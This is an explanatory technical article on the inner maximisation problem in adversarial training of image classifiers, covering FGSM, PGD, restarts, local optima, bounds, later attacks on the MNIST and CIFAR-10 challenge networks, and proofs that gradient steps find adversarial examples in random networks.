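# Local search and local optima in the inner maximisation of adversarial training

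## The optimisation problem inside adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's answer. The weakness it addresses became widely known in 2013, when researchers found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier name the wrong object. *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, gives a typical case. A network labels a picture "pig" with 91% confidence, then labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence after a faint, carefully computed noise pattern is added. A small change that turns a correct classification into a wrong one is called an adversarial example.

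Ordinary training adjusts the network on the original data. Adversarial training first looks, for each input, for the small change that most increases the network's loss, and then adjusts the network on the changed input. This inner optimisation problem is hard in theory, because the loss, as a function of the change, can have many separate peaks, and in the worst case no known fast method finds the highest. In practice, people take a few steps uphill along the gradient and stop. This raises the questions of how close the search comes to the highest peak and how close it needs to come.

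### The min-max formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole task into one expression, which later work has largely adopted:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the 784 pixel values of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard data set of 28 × 28 grey-scale images, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ, a list of the same length, to x, and the perturbation set S contains the changes that the attacker may make. The network's weights are θ. The loss L is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability falls (the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability). The inner maximum is therefore the highest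 loss that any allowed change can produce on this one input at the present weights. E averages this maximum over the data, and the outer minimisation is the search for weights that make the average small.

Because the maximum sits inside the minimum, the attacker moves second and can fit the change to whatever weights training has produced. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter, states this as an assumption that the attacker knows θ completely. If the true inner maximum is small at some input, no allowed change raises the loss there by much, whatever method the attacker uses. A search that stops short of the true maximum returns a smaller value, which does not give this guarantee.

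A choice of S is called a threat model. Most work allows every δ whose size, measured by a norm, is at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the summed squares, and a limit on it allows either a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. The limit must be modest for the task to make sense. As Mądry and colleagues point out, if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and Kolter also list rotations and translations among the changes one might allow. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a norm ball does not fully capture what looks similar to people, but it does make the attacker's power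 explicit and reproducible.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier one can write the inner maximum down. Such a classifier computes a score w·x + b and decides between two classes by the sign of the score. Adding δ shifts the score by w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ limit each δᵢ ranges freely between −ε and ε, so the attacker can treat the coordinates one at a time. To push the score up, the best choice is δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ), which contributes ε|wᵢ|. The best change overall is therefore

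δ = ε·sign(w), with a shift of ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

To push the score down, the attacker reverses every sign. The usual loss for this model rises steadily as the score moves towards the wrong side, so the same δ also maximises the loss. There is no inferior peak on which a search could get stuck. (Under an ℓ2 limit the best change points along w itself and shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂.)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the shift grows with the number of input coordinates. If w has n entries of average magnitude m, the shift is εmn, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With 784 pixels, an average magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 19.6. They applied the change to a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

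### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear around a typical input for the same trick to work. Near x the loss is roughly L(θ, x, y) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: a list that gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as the pixel value rises. Put g in the place of w, and the linear solution becomes

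δ = ε·sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step and requires one gradient computation. It maximises the linear approximation of the loss exactly, but maximises the true loss only to the extent that the approximation stays accurate up to distance ε. On an MNIST network that made few errors on clean digits, FGSM produced an error rate of 89.4% at ε = 0.25.

Where the loss curves, it makes sense to take a shorter step and recompute the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this repeatedly. The search goes uphill on the loss, but it is called descent because maximising the loss is equivalent to minimising its negative. The ℓ∞ form runs as follows.

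1. Draw a starting change δ at random from S.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ and add α·sign(gradient) to δ, where α is the step size.
3. Project, which means replacing δ by the nearest point of S. For an ℓ∞ limit this clips each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε; for an ℓ2 limit it shortens δ to length ε if it has grown too long.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, K, and return δ.

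A restart repeats the search from a new random starting point and keeps the best result so far. FGSM is the special case that takes a single step of size α = ε from δ = 0.

Besides adding variety, the random start helps guard against misleading gradients during training. According to the tutorial chapter, if every search began exactly at the data point, the network could end up with a loss surface that is shallow at those points and steep right beside them. Gradients computed at the data points would then mislead the search.

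On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel can therefore move at most 0.4 in total, which is enough to get from the centre of its allowed range to the edge, but not from one edge to the other. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained with 7 steps of size 2 at ε = 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The recipe has changed little since. *SORA* (2026), for example, trains with random starts and either 2 steps of 4/255 or 10 steps of 2/255.

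Using few steps is attractive because the inner maximisation accounts for all the compute that adversarial training needs beyond ordinary training, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), each step adds one backward pass through the network, so training with 7 steps takes about eight times as many backward passes as ordinary training.

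The measured accuracy of a network under attack depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same adversarially trained MNIST network with searches of different strength. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of 40-step PGD, 91.8% under one run of 100-step PGD, and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. The results don't show how much further, if at all, a better search would lower the accuracy.

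### An example with one coordinate

Once the loss has more than one peak, the end of a run depends on its start. A single coordinate is enough to see this. Let δ lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

h(δ) = 0.5·max(0, −δ) + 2·max(0, δ − 0.5).

A network with two hidden ReLU units (which output max(0, z) for an input z) computes exactly this function. To the left of 0, the loss rises gently to 0.5 at the left edge. Between 0 and 0.5, it is 0. Beyond 0.5, it climbs steeply to its global maximum of 1 at the right edge.

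Suppose PGD takes small steps from a uniformly random start. Half of all starts lie left of 0, where the gradient points left, so the run ends at δ = −1 with height 0.5. A quarter lie on the flat stretch, where the gradient is zero and the run stays where it began. The last quarter lie in the basin of the global maximum, the set of starting points from which local search reaches it, and end at height 1. Taking more steps doesn't change these outcomes, since every uphill step on the left leads further from the right-hand peak. FGSM from the unchanged input δ = 0 does not move if we take both the slope of each ReLU at its kink and sign(0) to be 0. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) explicitly states the convention for sign(0).

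### Lower bound, exact value, upper bound

The tutorial chapter divides methods for the inner problem into local search, exact combinatorial search and convex relaxation. Local search, which includes FGSM and PGD, finds a specific δ, and the loss at that δ is a lower bound on the true maximum. In the example, a single run gives a lower bound of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on where it starts.

Exact search relies on a ReLU network being piecewise linear. Each hidden unit is either off (output 0) or on (output z), and fixing that choice for every unit makes the network linear on the corresponding piece of the perturbation set. The two units of h give three pieces, and comparing the values of h at their endpoints, −1, 0, 0.5 and 1, shows that the maximum is 1. Each added unit can double the number of on-off patterns. Solvers formulate the search as a mixed-integer program and skip most patterns,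 but the problem is NP-complete, and running time limits them to fairly small networks.

Convex relaxation errs in the other direction, giving an upper bound on the maximum. It enlarges the set of things the network could do until the maximum becomes easy to compute, and since the enlarged set contains every real behaviour, its maximum is at least the true one. The crudest version tracks only the range of each unit. In the example, the first ReLU outputs at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so the bound is 0.5·1 + 2·0.5 = 1.5. This exceeds the true maximum of 1 because no single δ achieves both outputs. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) analyses in detail a tighter version that replaces the bent graph of each ReLU with the triangle above it. If the unit's input z ranges from −1 to 1, then at z = 0 the true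 output is 0, while the triangle permits anything up to 0.5. For h the triangles happen to give exactly 1, but in deep networks the slack accumulates from layer to layer.

If PGD finds no adversarial example, one may still exist, because the search may have missed it. A relaxation can rule out adversarial examples because the relaxed problem includes every possibility in the original one, so if it contains no adversarial example, the network has none either.

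The distance between the two bounds can be large. Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, to bound the smallest ε at which an adversarial example exists. Here PGD gives the upper bound, because it finds an actual example, and the relaxation gives the lower bound. The PGD bound was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the bound from an established relaxation, and the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation narrowed the gap only slightly. The ratio alone is not enough to determine which bound is loose. For MNIST networks small enough for an exact solver to finish, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports ℓ∞ results in which the best certified bound was less than half the true value, so the relaxations were loose in those cases. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*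 (2020) later presented a tighter relaxation outside the class that Salman and colleagues had studied.

Each kind of bound can also be used for training. Kolter and Wong (2017) minimise a relaxed upper bound on the worst-case loss, which yields a network with a proof of robustness on its training inputs. Exact search is impractical for training because it would require solving one integer program per example on every pass through the data. The quality of local search matters because, according to the tutorial chapter, training on it gives networks with better accuracy on clean data and against the best attacks available, even though it proves nothing.

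### What counts as success

An attacker needs only to cross the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. How hard that is depends on where the boundary lies relative to the peaks. Suppose that in the one-coordinate example the network errs once h reaches 0.8. Only runs that start in the right-hand basin succeed, so a single run fails with probability 0.75, and ten independent restarts all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, about 5.6%. If a height of 0.4 is enough, runs that reach the lower peak on the left also succeed, and ten restarts all fail about once in a million trials. The landscape and the search are the same in both cases, so a high attack success rate can be due to a good search or a low boundary.

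Reaching the global maximum of the loss is a stricter requirement, and agreement between repeated runs is weaker evidence for it than it seems. For example, the loss could be the sum of 784 copies of h, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. PGD then moves each pixel independently, so a run reaches the true maximum of 784 only if every pixel starts in its right-hand basin, which will never happen in practice. The final losses average 0.5 per pixel, or 392, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the runs agree closely even though they end near half the maximum. Trained networks need not resemble this construction, but it shows that agreement between restarts does not imply that they are near the global maximum.

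In training, a changed input is useful if it moves the weights in a helpful direction. Treat the two coefficients of h, 0.5 and 2, as weights to be trained. A run that ends at δ = −1 lowers the first coefficient and leaves the second unchanged, so the worst case stays at 1. But the next visit to the same input begins from a new random start, and on average one visit in four ends at δ = 1 and lowers the second coefficient. Mądry and colleagues use a single random start per visit in training because, they argue, restarts within a batch bring no benefit when each example will get a new start on the next pass.

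Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for updating the weights at the worst-case input, assumes an exact maximum, so it does not quantify the harm done when the inner search falls short. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) bounds this harm for a related problem in which the attacker incurs a penalty for moving the data instead of facing a fixed limit. If the loss is convex in the weights θ, then after H weight updates the worst-case loss of the averaged weights exceeds the best attainable value by at most a term that shrinks like 1/√H plus the average shortfall of the inner search, which longer training does not reduce. Neural-network losses are not convex in θ, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect the conclusion to carry over only near local minima.

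A search that is adequate for training may be inadequate for evaluating the result. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which uses an adversarial loss for a quite different purpose, keeps one set of adversarial values from batch to batch during training and improves it with three gradient-based steps each time. For evaluation, it starts from fresh values and takes more steps, because training might have trapped the persistent search at a local extremum and so made its loss useless.

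## One hundred thousand restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The loss of a real image classifier depends on hundreds or thousands of pixel values, too many to plot it and look for the highest point. Mądry and colleagues instead ran PGD many times from different starting points and compared where the runs ended. Earlier researchers had judged the inner maximisation too hard and replaced the loss with its linear approximation, which leads to FGSM. The experiments suggested that the problem was more tractable than those researchers had thought.

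### Where the runs ended

For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. They first chose an image, started 20 PGD runs at random points of its perturbation set and recorded the loss at every step. The loss rose similarly in each run and levelled off after a small number of steps. The final values were fairly close together, especially on CIFAR-10, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

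Twenty runs could easily miss a rare outcome. Another experiment therefore used 100,000 uniformly random starts for each of five test images from each data set, and continued each PGD run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image and network again formed a narrow cluster, with no outliers.

Mądry and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distances and the angles between the final points to check whether all the runs had climbed the same peak. The distances were close to those expected between two random points in the perturbation set. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, that expected distance is about 6.9, ignoring the limits on pixel values, while opposite corners of the set are 16.8 apart. The angles were close to 90°, as they are between random directions in a high-dimensional space. The runs had found many separate peaks, whose positions were almost unrelated.

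They also measured the loss along the straight line between two peaks. It was highest at the ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle, where it was still considerably higher than at a random point of the perturbation set. Some of the adversarial changes had a negative inner product with the gradient at the unchanged image, so they pointed partly against the direction in which the loss first rises. The correlation with that gradient weakened as the allowed change grew.

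### PGD as a universal first-order adversary

A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that such an attack "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD", and they call PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order approaches. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack, which in their view included all the approaches in use in 2017.

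"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that its experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. It argues that first-order methods would have trouble finding such maxima, since even a large number of restarts had not found one. It compares this with cryptography, which only requires a system to withstand attackers with a polynomial amount of computing time. The comparison is imperfect because the cryptographic limit covers every algorithm that runs within the time allowed, whereas the first-order limit covers one family of methods, and a real attacker need not stay within it.

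The paper also tests the adversarially trained networks against other attacks. One keeps the PGD steps but replaces cross-entropy with a loss proposed by Carlini and Wagner, which compares the network's scores for the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class. On MNIST, 40 steps on this loss reduced accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 93.2% for 40 steps on cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, 30 steps reduced it to 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for 20 steps on cross-entropy. Adversarial examples computed on a different network and then transferred reduced accuracy less, to no lower than 95.4% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

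These results fit the conjecture, but the test was not very demanding because the attacks with access to the network's gradients were all close relatives of PGD. One of them, a version of PGD that aimed at a particular wrong class, did slightly better than the original, leaving 92.7% accuracy on MNIST with the same 40 steps and single start. Later work developed this idea much further.

### Why restarts still change the accuracy

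If all runs end at nearly the same loss, a single run might seem to be enough. The accuracy of the adversarially trained MNIST network under PGD shows that it is not:

| PGD steps | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the strongest of these searches fools the network on 390 images that the weakest one leaves correctly classified. Adding only restarts gains 280 images, and adding only steps gains 140.

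On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8, Mądry and colleagues lengthened the attack from 7 to 20 steps of size 2. The accuracy of their main network fell from 50.0% to 45.8%, and that of a narrower network fell from 47.1% to 43.7%. Seven steps can move a pixel value by at most 14, but its allowed range is 16 wide, so a run that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. They report that changing other settings of the attack did not decrease accuracy significantly further.

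Accuracy can fall even though the losses are concentrated, because accuracy depends only on whether a run crosses the decision boundary. If the cross-entropy is below 0.69, the correct label has more than half of the probability, so the network classifies the image correctly. If it is above 2.30, the correct label has less than a tenth, so with ten classes some other label must have more. The boundary lies somewhere between these values. Suppose the final losses for one image average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network misclassifies the image when the loss is above 0.70. On a graph from 0 to 10, the losses would look like a single spike. One run would have about a 2.3% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 20 runs succeeds would be about 37%.

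If the cluster of losses lies far above the boundary, a more thorough search makes little difference. The wide CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training classified 4.1% of the images correctly after 7 steps of the search and 3.5% after 20. Adversarial training lowers the losses and leaves many images near the boundary, where a small gain in loss can decide whether the network misclassifies them.

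The 100,000-start experiment also probably included few of the images for which restarts matter. With 100 steps, going from one start to 20 lowers MNIST accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. There is about an 88% chance that five test images picked at random would include none from this 2.5%.

The starting point may matter on MNIST partly because the robust network thresholds its input. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) for a pixel value x, so its output and gradient are both zero until the pixel is bright enough. This resembles the flat stretch in the one-coordinate example. If the threshold lies inside a pixel's allowed range, a run that starts above it can have a gradient to follow, while a run that starts below it gets none through that filter.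 Mądry and colleagues do not draw this connection, and whether it explains the effect of restarts would need a separate test.

### From similar losses to the highest loss

Similar final losses do not imply that the runs came near the global maximum. In the sum of 784 copies of the one-coordinate function, the runs cluster around 392, half the true maximum, and 100,000 restarts would hardly help. The best of them would reach about 435, and a run attains the maximum only about once in 10⁴⁷² tries. The arithmetic here is an illustration and does not come from Mądry and colleagues. (An attacker who knew how the function was built would simply move every pixel to the right edge.)

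The example also reproduces most of the geometry. Two final points differ by an angle of about 87°. They are about 34 apart, compared with 23 for two random points, so they are even further apart than the peaks in the real networks. The loss along the line between them is convex and falls to about 208 in the middle, roughly half its value at the ends. The only finding that does not carry over is that the loss in the middle is considerably higher than at a random point, as Mądry and colleagues found. Here it is barely higher, because a random point has a loss of about 196. Real networks evidently have a different structure, but a high loss between the known peaks does not limit the height of peaks elsewhere.

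What 100,000 unsuccessful starts do limit is how often a random start can land in a better basin. If the basin contains a share p of all starts, the probability that every start misses it is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in 100,000, so one can say with 95% confidence that the share is no larger than that. (This too is a calculation added here, and it applies to each image separately.)

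A basin can occupy such a small share of the perturbation set and still be wide in all 784 dimensions. A box-shaped basin that covers 98% of the allowed range of every pixel would contain only 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the set, or about one start in 7.6 million, so the experiment would almost certainly miss it. A basin whose shape depended on only a few pixels would be much larger and easier to hit. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about which better maxima can exist, but it can't rule out ones whose basins span most of every pixel's range.

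Direct evidence also shows that ordinary PGD misses points with higher loss on these networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked 1,000 test images per data set, using the robust networks of Mądry and colleagues and those from another training method. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and added momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. They compared it with Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far. Auto-PGD reached a higher average loss on every network and for every budget from 25 to 1,000 steps. The fixed-step runs tended to level off at lower values, whatever the step size.

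A curve can therefore level off because of the step rule as much as the landscape. A run with a fixed step may jump back and forth across a peak that shorter steps would climb. The comparison does not show how far either method is from the global maximum, and the average loss can rise because of images that the network already misclassifies. Still, Auto-PGD almost always produced a lower accuracy as well. Auto-PGD is a first-order method, so the conjecture is consistent with this result only if "PGD" includes better-tuned versions of the same search, or if one regards the extra loss as insignificant.

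### The analogy with training

Mądry and colleagues remark that their findings echo a folklore belief about why neural networks can be trained. The training loss, as a function of the weights, also has many separate local optima, but these tend to have very similar values, so it hardly matters which one a run ends in. The inner maximisation might be easy for the same reason.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, reject the analogy. Training a neural network is typically overparametrised, meaning that the network has more adjustable weights than the data require and many different settings of them fit the data. They call finding the worst change to an input "severely underparametrized" and conclude that it does not share the benign landscape of training. They see this as why attacks increasingly depend on random starts, restarts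 and other heuristics. Robey (2024) repeats the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

The MNIST network does have far more weights, roughly three million, than the 784 pixel values the attacker controls. But Robey and colleagues offer this as a general argument, supported by references to theory about training, and do not measure the input landscape to confirm it. It is also unclear that counting variables favours their conclusion. Training must fit tens of thousands of images with one set of weights, while an attacker who only wants an error must make one wrong class outscore the correct one on a single image. By that count, the attacker has plenty of freedom. The objection is stronger for an attacker who wants the highest loss, since having many ways to cross the boundary doesn't make the highest loss easy to reach.

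A clearer difference is that training has a known best value and the inner maximisation does not. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so if many training runs end near zero, they are all close to optimal. But if many runs of the inner maximisation end at a loss of 0.6, they don't show whether the global maximum is 0.65 or 6. Stopping training early can leave poor weights, which cause errors on test data, while stopping an attack early can make the network look more robust than it is.

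### Later attacks on the same networks

Mądry and colleagues trained a robust network for each data set, published the code and ran two public contests, *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017), inviting others to improve on their attacks. They kept the networks' weights secret at first, then released them in late 2017 and ranked attacks that used them. These networks differ from those used for the paper's accuracy tables, so the starting figures are slightly different. On MNIST, accuracy was 92.52% after one run of 100-step PGD and 89.62% after 50 restarts. On CIFAR-10, it was 47.04% after one run of 20 steps and 45.21% after ten restarts.

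Part of the remaining improvement came from running the same search for longer. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) tuned the step size, the update rule and the loss. With 100 steps and 50 restarts, this brought MNIST accuracy to 89.03%. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, accuracy was 88.21%. The longer search used 360 times as many steps in total and fooled the network on 82 more images out of 10,000.

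On CIFAR-10, extra restarts soon stopped helping, and Gowal and colleagues traced the problem to having several wrong classes. Their smallest example is a linear classifier with one input coordinate and three classes. Within the allowed range, one wrong class's score approaches the correct score as the input moves right but never overtakes it, while the other wrong class's score does overtake it as the input moves left. The usual attack maximises the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct one. This loss rises towards both ends, so a run that starts on the right climbs to the right edge and fails. If half of the starts lie on that side, two restarts succeed with a probability of 75%. The probability is lower if the right-hand peak has a larger basin.

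Local search can fail even on a linear classifier if there are three or more classes, whereas with two classes the loss has a single peak. Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with more than two classes. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, and 92.39% of the time when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable.

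Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, assigns a wrong class to each restart and maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score. For a linear classifier and a convex perturbation set, each of these differences is linear and every local maximum is global, so one restart per wrong class is guaranteed to find the optimal perturbation. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, but they expected the method to work well on networks that are nearly linear around their inputs. On a robust CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted with a single restart per wrong class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. On the contest network, it reduced accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for tuned PGD with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts.

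Mądry and colleagues defended their conjecture by inferring from the failure of many random restarts that first-order methods would struggle to find better maxima. That inference needs qualifying, because on CIFAR-10 an attacker who changed the objective could use the same gradients to easily find some adversarial examples that random restarts rarely reached.

Another limitation is that random starts can be far apart as images yet produce nearly the same network output. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found that uniformly random starts from the same image gave output vectors only 0.38 apart on average in a robust CIFAR-10 network. They instead picked a random direction in the space of outputs and took two gradient steps to move the output that way before starting PGD, which raised the average distance to 6.41. With 20 restarts and the same amount of computation,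 the new starts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.06% to 44.45%, and on a robust network for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, from 43.5% to 42.3%. The 100,000 starts of Mądry and colleagues were also uniformly random, so they may have sampled the network's behaviour less widely than one would expect from so many starts.

Neither method gained much on MNIST. With equal computation, the diversified starts lowered accuracy only from 90.31% to 90.21%. MultiTargeted left accuracy at 88.43%, making it a slightly weaker attack than tuned PGD. Tashiro and colleagues suspect that the MNIST network contains fewer non-linear transformations, so varied inputs already produce varied outputs. Gowal and colleagues observe that the network is neither linear nor smooth near the data points, so the number of starts matters more than the choice of loss. Both could be right, because a network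 with few non-linear transformations can still be highly non-linear near its inputs, but neither group tested its explanation against the other's.

The main results on the contest networks are:

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One PGD run (100 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10) | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| The same with 50 restarts on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10 | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Tuned PGD, Gowal and colleagues | 88.21% | 44.51% |
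| MultiTargeted, Gowal and colleagues | 88.43% | 44.05% |
| Tuned PGD with diversified starts, Tashiro and colleagues | 88.13% | 44.00% |

The lowest accuracy on the MNIST leaderboard is 88.00%, from an attack submitted in August 2021, and the contest stopped accepting entries in May 2022. Over four years, later attacks found adversarial examples for 162 more MNIST images than the early runs of PGD with restarts. On CIFAR-10, Tashiro and colleagues found them for 121 more. The conjecture has held up well as a prediction about accuracy, provided that "PGD" means PGD with restarts. A single run overstated the accuracy by at least 4.5 percentage points on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10.

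Attacks that use no gradients of the network came surprisingly close to PGD's results. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) presents SignHunter, which repeatedly queries the network and observes how its output changes. With at most 5,000 queries per image, it reduced accuracy to 91.47% in the MNIST contest and 47.16% in the CIFAR-10 contest, about as far as a single PGD run with full access. Square Attack, which Croce and Hein also class as a black-box method, reached 88.25% on MNIST, below PGD with 50 restarts and almost level with the tuned version. Because it does not follow gradients, there is no reason to expect it to get stuck at the same points as PGD, so its similar result is better evidence that PGD missed few adversarial examples than more PGD restarts would be. Both kinds of search could still miss the same examples, and only an exact check, which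 is feasible for small networks, can rule that out.

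## Random and smooth networks, where success is proved

Experiments on a few trained networks don't show why gradient ascent succeeds or how widely it does. Researchers have proved that it succeeds in two simpler settings: networks with random weights, and smooth losses combined with a penalty on the size of the change. But complexity theory shows that every fast search fails on some ReLU networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

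A proof about the search has to explain why it finds adversarial examples, not only why they exist. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, most of them lie close to any boundary between two sizeable classes. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that this geometric argument doesn't explain why a method as simple as FGSM finds adversarial examples.

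### One gradient step in a random two-layer network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

f(x) = k^(−1/2) · Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ·x), summed over ℓ = 1, …, k.

The input x has d coordinates and length √d. Each of the k hidden units computes w_ℓ·x, applies the activation ψ and multiplies the result by a_ℓ. The entries of each w_ℓ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and each a_ℓ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The sign of the network's output f(x) is the predicted class. The network is untrained, so "adversarial example" here only means a small change to x that flips the sign.

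The argument compares the height of f with its slope. Each product w_ℓ·x is a standard normal variable. Because the k terms have random signs, they largely cancel, and after division by √k the output has a typical size of order 1, however wide the network is. For ReLU units its standard deviation is about 0.71. The gradient is

∇f(x) = k^(−1/2) · Σ a_ℓ ψ′(w_ℓ·x) w_ℓ.

Each w_ℓ has length close to 1, and by the same cancellation the gradient's length is of order 1, again about 0.71 for ReLU units.

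The slope must also persist along the step. For a smooth ψ, moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most about r/√d, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At d = 10,000, a step of length 1 therefore changes the gradient by at most roughly 0.01. A function with a value of about 0.7 and a nearly constant slope of 0.7 reaches zero after a distance of about 1, which is about 1% of the input's length of 100.

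A random direction is far less effective because it is almost perpendicular to the gradient. A step of length 1 along it typically changes the output by only 0.71/√d, or 0.007. Random noise would need to be about as long as the input to flip the sign.

Bubeck and colleagues make this precise with a short lemma. If the gradient changes by at most a fraction κ of its original length during the step, then a step meant to change the output by η changes it by between (1 − κ)η and (1 + κ)η. They choose η at least ten times as large as the output and show that κ is at most 0.1, so the output must change sign. The step has length at most C√log(1/p), where C is a constant and p is the probability of failure. Reducing p from 1% to 0.01% increases this bound by a factor of only 1.4.

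For smooth activations, the theorem requires that ψ is not constant and that ψ and its derivative have bounded slopes. The width k can range from a constant that depends on p to almost exponential in d. For ReLU units, k must be at least of order d·log²d and well below exp(d^0.24).

ReLU units need a separate proof because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. A short step switches few units: for a fixed step of length 1 at d = 10,000, the bound in the proof gives each unit at most a 4.3% chance of switching. But the gradient depends on the weights, so the proof has to cover all directions at once, which leads to the stricter conditions on width. If all the unspecified constants were 1 and p were 5%, the two ReLU conditions would become compatible only at about ten million input coordinates.

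In experiments, the effect appears in much smaller networks. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a step along the gradient flipped the sign for all 10,000 combinations of network and input. At the smallest sizes, the search allowed steps longer than the input, so some flips there may not have been small changes. However, the average step needed stayed roughly constant as d and k grew.

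Bubeck and colleagues add that, for ReLU units, the direction Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ would also work in place of the gradient. This direction does not depend on x, so the same one works across inputs.

Because the gradient is nearly constant on these networks, the search not only fools the classifier but also comes close to the highest loss in the ball. Suppose the gradient at every point in a ball of radius r around x differs from g, the gradient at x, by at most κ‖g‖. A step of length r along g then changes the output by at least (1 − κ)r‖g‖, and no point in the ball changes it by more than (1 + κ)r‖g‖. With κ = 0.1, one step achieves at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the largest possible change.

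### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

The two-layer theorem improved on an earlier one by Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied random ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before, and proved that gradient descent with sufficiently small steps flips the sign of the output within a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

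Their proof holds even if the gradient is not nearly constant. The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices, with the columns of inactive units set to zero. A random matrix with far more columns than rows can lose most of its columns and still reach every direction of its output space. The gradient therefore stays above a fixed length throughout a ball around x, so the search cannot stall on a flat stretch and the output keeps moving until its sign flips. This guarantees success but not a near-maximal loss, because a gradient that stays long can still change direction.

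Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They rescaled the images to length 28 and ran gradient descent on 1,000 of them. For most of these images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. The networks had trained weights and 100 neurons in every hidden layer, so they met neither of the theorem's main assumptions.

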